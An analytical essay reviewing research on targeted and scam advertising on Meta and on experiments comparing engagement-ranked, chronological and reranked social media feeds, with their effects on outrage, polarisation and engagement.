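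*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) compared the products in people's targeted ads with alternatives they could have bought. Each participant judged products from ads that had targeted them online, competing products and randomly chosen ones, so differences in taste between people couldn't explain the results. An expanded 2023 version by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues reports two such experiments.

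According to Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023), which summarises the expanded version, the first experiment had 489 participants. They were less familiar with the sellers in the targeted ads and thought the products were of lower quality. The prices were also higher. Digital Content Next represents publishers, which compete with Meta and Google for advertising money, so it has reason to welcome this result.

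Higher prices fit the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which buyers who trust ads too much let sellers charge more. But a small shop may also charge more because it has higher costs than a large retailer and has to pay for its ads. An unfamiliar seller isn't necessarily a bad one, since one purpose of ads is to introduce people to new shops. The experiments compare offers and don't follow people after a purchase, so they show that the targeted product may be a worse deal, but not how often people buy it and regret it.

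### Who gets the worst ads

Average effects are a poor measure of the harm from ads if a small group of people sees most of the harmful ones. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, recorded the ads that 132 American users saw on their computers, following each user for three months. Human coders sorted 32,587 of the ads into categories, checking sellers' websites and reviews when they suspected deception.

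The researchers also asked participants about a sample of the ads they had been shown. Participants disliked about half of the deceptive ads, clickbait and ads that seemed to break Facebook's rules, compared with 29% of ordinary ads. They also disliked ads on sensitive subjects, such as loans, gambling and weight loss, more than ordinary ads. The researchers called all four kinds "problematic".

These ads made up 12% of what the average participant saw, but 36 of the 132 participants received 80% of all showings of deceptive ads. For ordinary ads, 60 participants received the same share. The share of problematic ads was about five percentage points higher among participants born before 1980 than among younger ones.

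Advertisers could have caused this by targeting older people, and the targeting data suggest that some did. To separate advertisers' choices from Facebook's, Ali and colleagues looked only at ads whose advertisers had accepted the default audience of all American adults. Among these ads, the share of problematic ads was still 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants, and the share of clickbait was 4.1 points higher. The share of deceptive ads was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants than for others, a difference that did not appear across all ads. Black participants saw more clickbait overall but not among the untargeted ads, which suggests that advertisers' targeting caused the difference.

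Facebook's predictions are the most likely reason for the differences that remain. If older people have clicked on more clickbait in the past, the system will predict more such clicks and favour those ads when choosing what to show them. But competition between advertisers could produce a similar pattern. If respectable advertisers bid more for young users, cheap clickbait will win more of its slots among older users. The researchers couldn't see advertisers' budgets, so they couldn't rule out differences in spending.

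The study had only 132 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. "Problematic" is also a broad label. Women saw fewer problematic ads mainly because they saw fewer financial ads, a category that included ordinary savings accounts as well as expensive loans. The study has no record of who clicked or bought.

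### Scam ads and the people who click on them

In November 2025 Reuters published details from Meta's internal documents on scam ads, and more in December. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reports. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. That would be about four for each daily user, even at Meta's current 3.64 billion.

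The documents also describe how people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to their interests. This follows from the ad auction, in which a higher estimated action rate helps an ad win. Clicking on an ad for a fake investment scheme raises the predicted chance that the same person will click on another, whether or not they lost money on the first.

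Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the estimate was lower but Meta still suspected fraud, it made the advertiser pay more to win ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". Advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent could therefore keep advertising, even though nine in ten of them would be frauds if the estimates were accurate.

Reuters doesn't give the formula for the penalty, but suppose it halves the value of a suspected scammer's bid, and the scammer offers $2 per click. For a typical user with a 1% chance of clicking, the scam ad is now worth 1 cent and loses to an honest ad worth 1.5 cents. For someone whose past clicks have raised that chance to 4%, the scam ad is worth 4 cents and still wins. A penalty like this would reduce the total number of scam ads, but the remaining ones would be concentrated among the people most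 likely to respond, who might therefore benefit least.

Meta also weighed enforcement against income. In a February 2025 document, Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million over six months. In China, a special team cut the share of Meta's advertising revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. A Reuters reporter later used agencies that resell Meta's ads to run an ad promising a 10% weekly return. It reached more than 20,000 people and drew dozens of enquiries, and the reporter told those who replied that it was a test.

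In his replies, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, didn't dispute the loop but said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work against fraud. He said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he wouldn't give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, and that the China team was always meant to be temporary. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and tests of the penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

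On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, an EU law on the duties of online platforms, by doing too little about scam ads. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that the ads had billions of views in the EU and that a final ruling against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission wants better checks on advertisers and easier ways to report scams, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Meta told the Associated Press that it "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

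Meta has done better in American courts. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out a case about fraudulent property ads in June 2026. Another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over investment scams that had cost people nearly $30 million. That decision depended on whether federal securities law bars such claims under state law, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*, so it offers little evidence about how Meta chose whom to show the ads. The Consumer Federation of America is still pursuing its own case. It disputes that Section 230, a US law that protects websites from much of the liability for what others post, gives Meta sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

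### The missing experiment

Scam ads are the strongest evidence here that ad delivery can work against users, because hardly anyone wants to be defrauded. The loop shows that the system acts on a person's clicks whether or not those clicks did them any good, but it doesn't show that the clicks were impulsive. In one fraud described by Reuters, people who clicked on an ad joined WhatsApp groups where fake advisers eventually persuaded them to buy overpriced shares. The process began with a quick tap, but many victims may have thought hard before they invested.

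The same uncertainty affects the audit of problematic ads. Older people may click on more clickbait because they act on impulse, are less familiar with its tricks, or have more time to look. A model can predict their clicks without distinguishing between these reasons. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ad delivery exploits people's responsiveness, sometimes in ways that harm them. The narrower claim that it exploits impulsive responses is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly in a feed.

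Shopping experiments have come closer. In one, participants, some using an ad blocker, chose products online, then bought one with their own bank cards and rated their satisfaction a few weeks later. Blocking the ads made no statistically significant difference to the prices they paid, the time they spent searching or their satisfaction. But these people had set out to shop, and an ad that interrupts someone watching videos may have a very different effect.

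A platform could test the claim in a feed by keeping the number of ads the same and randomly assigning people to two groups. One group would get ads ranked by the predicted chance of a prompt purchase, as now. The other would get ads ranked by the predicted chance that the person buys something and is still glad of it a month later. The platform would compare spending, returns, complaints and regret across everyone in both groups, including people who bought nothing, because the change would also affect who buys. It could also check whether any difference was larger late at night or among people who had said they wanted to spend less.

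If 5% of people regretted a purchase from an ad in a given month under the current system and 4% did under the alternative, the experiment would need about 6,700 survey answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta's 2022 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the two groups combined. Outside researchers would find the experiment much harder to run, because a browser extension can swap the ads on a page but can't rerun Meta's auction with a different goal.

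## Engagement-ranked feeds compared with chronological ones

Outside researchers can test how a platform orders posts much more easily than how it chooses ads, because services such as X let people switch to a chronological feed. Bluesky, a smaller service that resembles X, also lets researchers build their own feeds. In comparisons between feeds, engagement ranking fairly consistently shows people more anger and conflict, but it is much less clear whether this changes their opinions.

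### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to rate tweets from both kinds of feed. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed together in random order. Some took part more than once, so there were 1,730 sessions in total.

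The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A plus sign means a higher value for the tweets that the algorithm picked.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing party | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's warmth towards the opposing party after reading | not asked | −0.17 |
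| Reader wants to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

About 62% of the political tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The figures for hostility to the other party were 46% and 38%. People therefore already saw a lot of political anger from the accounts they followed, and the algorithm increased the proportion. Readers also felt slightly happier after reading the algorithm's tweets (0.12 SD), so it seems to have favoured tweets that provoke strong feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant.

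Readers may misjudge an author's mood, but the results were similar when GPT-4 labelled the tweets. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

Engagement ranking had a similar effect on Bluesky, where the researchers controlled the whole feed. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the November 2024 US presidential election. One feed was chronological, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one limited the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content were each about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in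 the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it.

A reviewer of the research plan, whose comments *Nature* published with Brady (2026), thought that measuring the content of the feeds was "almost like a manipulation check", meaning a test of whether the researchers had built what they intended. That is a fair description of measuring the third feed, which they designed to show fewer toxic posts. But they designed the engagement feed only to predict engagement, so the extra outrage in it is evidence about what people on Bluesky respond to. It doesn't show how strongly X or Facebook would promote the same posts, because the researchers could only imitate those companies' systems.

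The results from Facebook are more mixed. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, which included another presidential election. The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The shares below for the usual feed come from the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, and those for the chronological feed are calculated from the changes it reports.

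| Share of posts on Facebook | Usual feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | about 1.8% |

The chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43%, which fits the results from Twitter and Bluesky, but it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. On Instagram it raised that share by 22% and did not reduce uncivil posts.

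### Meta's emergency changes

The 69% figure is disputed because Meta changed the usual feed while the researchers were using it as their comparison. Around the election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, intended to make unreliable news less visible. The original paper didn't report them.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Meta's data to count how often people viewed news articles. They found that the share of these views that went to untrustworthy news fell by around 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, to early March. They argue that this could explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

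If the emergency changes caused the whole fall and lasted throughout the experiment, a rough calculation suggests that without them, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of the usual feed instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then have been 28% higher than the usual feed's share, not 69% higher. This probably overcorrects, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Without the emergency changes, the chronological feed would probably still have shown more content from untrustworthy sources, but by a smaller margin than in the original paper.

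*Science*, which published the original study, later ran an editorial saying that Meta's emergency measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

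Meta could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. But these safeguards don't stop a company from changing its product halfway through a study. Bagchi and colleagues point out that academics register their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, called the research rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (quoted in Prithvi Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

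### Do people want what the algorithm picks?

People spend more time on a platform when it ranks their feed by engagement. The volunteers in the 2020 experiment were already unusually heavy users. Those with the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed cut time by about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). If nothing else changed, Meta would show about 21% fewer ads, which gives it a strong reason not to make a chronological feed the default.

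People spent some of that time on other platforms that rank their own recommendations. According to Prithvi Iyer's summary, those with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer. But Milli and colleagues found that users had only a tiny preference overall for the tweets the algorithm picked, and preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. If time spent showed what people want, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's picks. The two-system model predicts this kind of gap between revealed and stated preference. Stated preference is still a limited measure of user welfare, because a person might want fewer tweets like one they have just read and yet be glad to have read it.

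Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for part of the gap. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their algorithmic "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains only accounts they follow. The researchers scored the posts for the same values. Posts from followed accounts tended to match a person's values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them.

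Replies seem to be the main reason. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up 6.8% of participants' interactions, but people often used them to argue with posts they objected to. The algorithm appears to learn more from these rare replies than from likes. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, 7 replies would count for about twice as much as 93 likes. Someone who mostly likes garden pictures but occasionally argues with a politician could therefore end up with a feed full of politicians.

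The mismatch was larger for Democrats. The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East that the content the algorithm promoted was more than four times more misaligned for Democrats, and that Democrats objected more strongly than Republicans to the posts they replied to. Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content for Democrats to disagree with.

The audit is observational, so it can't prove that replying to an infuriating post leads to more of them. The For You feed also includes posts from strangers, who may be less likely to share a user's values however the posts are ranked. But after the paper came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed part of the explanation. He said that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that X had since given it a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, which cut ragebait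 by an order of magnitude. X hasn't published data to support this. If Bier is right, X reduced ragebait while still ranking by engagement, by changing whose posts benefit most from a predicted reply.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. Each person had rated roughly 20 tweets. The researchers scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they didn't want to. They then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between the parties.

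However, nearly all of the new feed's fall in hostility came from leaving out the other side's attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks on the opposing party stayed about as common as before. Twitter's algorithm had widened people's political exposure a little, as the opposing side wrote 16% of the political tweets it picked, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Those extra tweets may not have done much for understanding between the parties, since the algorithm's selection left readers thinking worse of the other party on average.

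The researchers mostly avoided this side effect by changing how they broke ties, which were common because tweets could get only three possible scores. Favouring tied tweets without hostility to a political opponent greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. But nobody used any of these feeds, and each drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could search thousands of posts and might find civil ones from the other party that people would be happy to see.

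A platform would also need to predict these answers, because it can't survey everyone about every post. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies already do this to some extent and that it can improve user retention. Engagement still dominates, partly because companies have much more data on it.

The third feed on Bluesky, which Brady and colleagues call "diversified extremity", is a more realistic test because people used it for eight weeks. It ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The researchers scored posts for toxicity and constructiveness with Google's Perspective software, which let them keep strong moral opinions while removing personal attacks.

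After the election, people with this feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. They also judged more accurately how acceptable other users found posting toxic content. People with the engagement feed underestimated how much others disapproved, and came to see their network as more hostile to the opposing party.

This suggests that a feed can be calmer without being duller. Posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly between the feeds either, although the test was narrow, covering two months on a left-leaning service. A company would also want to know whether people with the third feed spent as long on the app and were as likely to be using it a year later.

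### Switching an algorithm on and off

In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed changed what people saw, but after three months they didn't differ significantly from the others in affective polarisation, political knowledge or their views on issues. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that in a later experiment from the same project, removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds also did not measurably shift their beliefs.

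The 2020 findings, which Meta has cited in its defence, show only what happens when people stop using an algorithm after years of exposure to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as the effect of turning it off. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% had switched to the chronological one. The researchers assigned the feeds at random within each group, so they could measure both effects.

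| Effect in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
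| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on engagement and on all the policy and news attitudes, but not on partisanship, affective polarisation or wellbeing. Switching it off had no significant effects. The first result comes from about 1,200 people and the second from about 3,800, so the researchers would almost certainly have detected it if switching off had reversed the combined shift of 0.12 SD.

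These effects are modest. For example, among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed held the strongest view against the Trump investigations, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises largely from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Some people who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists they found this way. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows, so these activists would still appear after the person switched the algorithm off.

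The researchers tested this by examining what participants would have seen in their chronological feeds at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had never left the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off made no such difference. This is good supporting evidence, although only 599 people installed the software that collected their feeds at that stage.

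People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users. They were slightly older and more likely to have gone to college, and they used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

The conservative direction of the shift may well be specific to X, since another platform's algorithm might favour different content. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, though an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts before he bought the company. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while those of Democrats hardly changed.

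If the explanation is right, it helps explain why the 2020 experiment found no change in attitudes. Facebook's algorithm might have influenced people years earlier, by introducing them to pages and groups that stayed in their feeds after the researchers removed the ranking. But many Facebook connections are friends and relatives people already knew, so this process may matter less there. To test this, researchers would have to switch Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it, and such people are very hard to find.

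### Why feeds change more than minds

A platform's software determines what appears on the screen, so a new ranking rule changes the feed immediately, and researchers can measure the change across millions of posts. Users' opinions also depend on family, television, party loyalty and the news. A large percentage change in a feed can also be small in absolute terms. The 43% fall in uncivil posts on Facebook meant one or two fewer in every hundred posts, and it would be surprising if that alone changed how a lifelong Democrat felt about Republicans.

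In these experiments, ranking affected people's quick reactions and their impressions of other users more than their settled attitudes. Even on X, where ranking changed opinions about current events, it did not change feelings about the two parties.

Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that short product tests rarely change stable attitudes, even when the product matters. Iyer worked on these problems at Meta for more than four years. They describe an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general survey measures of wellbeing. The Facebook researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences, such as whether they had recently seen something that upset them.

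Detecting small effects also requires large samples. A reviewer of the Bluesky plan pointed to a Facebook experiment with 17,635 people that found effects on affective polarisation of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations (SD). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD in a single survey, a researcher needs about 6,300 people in each group. The Bluesky experiment had fewer than 700 in each. Its weekly surveys made the estimates more precise, but it could still easily have missed an effect of that size on people's own attitudes.

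The 2020 experiment was much larger, so its result deserves more weight. It is fairly good evidence that switching the average user to a chronological feed for three months does little to reduce affective polarisation. But it changed the feeds of individual users, not of everyone around them. If engagement ranking encourages politicians to write angrier posts, both groups will live with angrier politics, and comparing them will show no difference. Iyer and Schroeder think this is potentially one of the largest effects of social media. Testing it would require changing the ranking for whole communities, and nobody has done that for long enough.

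### What is wrong with a chronological baseline

Chronological feeds give the most space to whoever posts most. If someone follows 30 friends who each post once a day and one news site that posts 60 times a day, two-thirds of their chronological feed will come from the news site. On X, news organisations supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as the algorithm demoting the news, but some of the difference may reflect how often news organisations post.

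The two feeds usually also draw on different posts. X's algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing it with the chronological feed tests both the order of posts and the wider selection. Facebook comparisons have a similar problem because its feed can include posts from every group a user has joined. Iyer and Schroeder point out that group posts were never meant to be shown chronologically without limiting people who post constantly. They expect a chronological feed of only friends' original posts to perform very differently.

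Companies also use ranking to limit material they consider harmful, as Meta did after the 2020 election. When researchers replace a ranked feed with a chronological one, they remove these protections as well as the ranking by engagement. This may be why Facebook users saw less incivility but more unreliable content in the chronological feed. The experiment made both changes at once, so it can't show what users would see if Meta kept the protections but stopped ranking by engagement.

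Past rankings influence chronological feeds too. They affect which accounts people follow, and the people behind those accounts may have learned to write posts that attract replies. A person who switches to the chronological feed will still see posts written for an audience that mostly uses the ranked one. Comparisons between the two feeds may therefore understate how much engagement ranking has changed what people see. Milli and colleagues suggest that the long-term effects of engagement ranking on anger and hostility could be larger than those they measured.

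## Experiments that change what a feed rewards

A chronological feed discards a platform's ranking system, so testing one can't show what would happen if the company kept ranking posts but favoured different ones. Researchers have begun to test this by altering feeds inside people's web browsers, without the platforms' help. They have found that toxic posts raise engagement, at least on Facebook, and that people spend almost as much time on some calmer feeds. It is much less clear whether the changes leave users better off.

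### How a browser extension reorders a feed

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension (a small program that users add to their browser) that changes X's "For You" feed before it appears on screen. X sends the feed in batches of 35 posts, five of them ads. The extension sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server, where software identifies the political ones, scores them and reorders the batch.

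Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook and Reddit, a site of discussion forums. Their browser extension could add and remove posts as well as reorder them. Scoring posts takes time, and the delay alone might put people off, so the researchers also sent the control group's posts through their server and returned everyone's posts after the same half-second.

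An extension like this can't change the feed in a phone app, where most people do most of their scrolling. It also doesn't change creators' incentives, and the volunteers' friends still use the ordinary feed and share what they find there. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger effects if a platform made the same change for everyone. That seems likely, but creators might learn to game the new ranking, as they now game the ordinary one with clickbait.

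Recruiting volunteers is expensive. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 and contacted more than 250,000 people. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, though dropout rates were similar across feeds.

### Five alternative rankings

The researchers held a contest for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned each of the 9,386 Americans to keep their usual feeds or to use one of the five alternatives on all three platforms. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

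- "Bridging" moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- "Bridging, less toxic" did the same but also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- "Surprising posts" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- "Shared approval" replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
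- "Added news" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

In the table below, an asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The last three columns give the change in minutes per day.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Quality of experiences (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
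| Bridging, less toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Surprising posts | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Shared approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Polarisation fell very slightly overall. Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two ratings, which averaged about 40 points, shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Wellbeing did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average shift of more than about 0.04 SD in either direction.

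The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the new feeds had changed nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would have been a 40% chance of at least one significant result. But polarisation fell with all five rankings, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found something similar on X, where moving hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party. That figure isn't quite comparable with the 1.5-point change, part of which came from people cooling towards their own side. Still, both experiments suggest that a less hostile feed can slightly reduce hostility between the parties.

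Participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in their desktop browsers, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the reported changes are a fall of 7% on Facebook, a rise of 11% on X and a fall of 11% on Reddit. These overall figures are almost identical to the paper's results for the two bridging rankings alone. This is probably because the paper's statistical model compares people whose feeds changed on the same dates, and the control group's dates match only those two rankings, which started about a month before the others. A simple average of all five rankings gives −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit.

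X already ranks posts to hold people's attention, but it has also given heavy weight to replies, and the posts that start arguments may not be the ones that keep people reading. Changing the ranking could therefore make people stay longer. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms haven't necessarily found the best available balance between business and social benefit.

The "quality of experiences" column combines questions about good experiences, such as learning something useful, with questions about bad ones, such as seeing something upsetting. Reported experiences got worse mainly for people whose feeds had added news or surprising posts. News is often unpleasant, and both rankings filled space with posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The less toxic bridging feed is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarisation without clearly worsening people's experiences,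 much like the Bluesky feed that limits extreme users. The bridging feed changed total time across the three platforms by less than 1%, though the true effect could plausibly range from a 4% fall to a 3% rise.

### Does toxic content pay?

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether platforms profit from harmful posts. In the summer of 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. The extension estimated the share of readers who would call a piece of text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. After two weeks of recording, it began hiding everything on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3. It did this for about half of the participants, for six weeks, without telling them.

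The extension hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev reports these effects:

| Effect of hiding toxic content | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9% | No clear change |
| Posts and comments loaded | −23% | No clear change |
| Ads loaded | −27% | −6% |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% |
| Toxicity of what users wrote themselves | −30% | −25% |

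The counts of posts and ads include any that the extension hid, so the declines reflect people scrolling less. On Facebook, the number of ads fell by more than the time people spent, probably because the platform places ads between posts in the feed and people scrolled through about a quarter fewer posts. On Twitter, people spent about as long as before but made 1.4 fewer visits a day, and the fall in ads was only marginally significant. Time on YouTube fell by 7%.

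The average participant loaded 2.3 fewer Facebook ads a day. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand ads, Facebook would lose about 1.5 cents per person a day, or $5.60 a year. Advertisers might pay more to appear beside civil posts, which would offset some of the loss. Twitter's ad prices are only weak evidence for this. After Elon Musk bought the company and many advertisers complained about the content near their ads, the average price per thousand ads fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but it rose to $2.23 in 2024.

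Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly rival social media. Hiding ads had caused little such movement, so a company may worry more about losing users to competitors if it removes toxic posts than if it changes its ads. Users' own posts also became less toxic, which benefits the people who read them, but the company that hides the original posts may get little of that benefit.

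The evidence for an effect on Facebook is fairly strong. The evidence for an effect across all three platforms combined is weaker, and that result was significant only at the 10% level under a more cautious statistical method. The experiment also had no group with harmless posts hidden at random, so some of the drop in engagement could have come from having fewer posts to read.

The researchers therefore ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, who copied out the text of social media posts. Some got a toxic post and others a milder version, such as "I hate Mondays" in place of a similarly worded racist statement. Those given a toxic post were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments below it, compared with an average of 34%, although they earned nothing by doing so. This suggests that toxicity itself makes people curious.

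The participants then named the payment they would want for copying 100 more posts. People who had seen the racist post asked for 62 cents more than those who had seen the mild version, when the average was about $13. Seeing an obscene insult made no difference to the amount people asked for. Hateful posts may therefore attract clicks from people who would rather not have read them, as the two-system model predicts, but this evidence comes from only one example of each type of post. The main experiment found no significant change in wellbeing or in how much people valued the extension. Only about half of the participants answered that survey, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

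### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

A later experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), was designed to measure mental health. It used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, once during the 2024 election campaign and again in 2025, and added a control group whose extension hid posts at random. The main analysis covers 664 people, who answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before the experiment and after six weeks.

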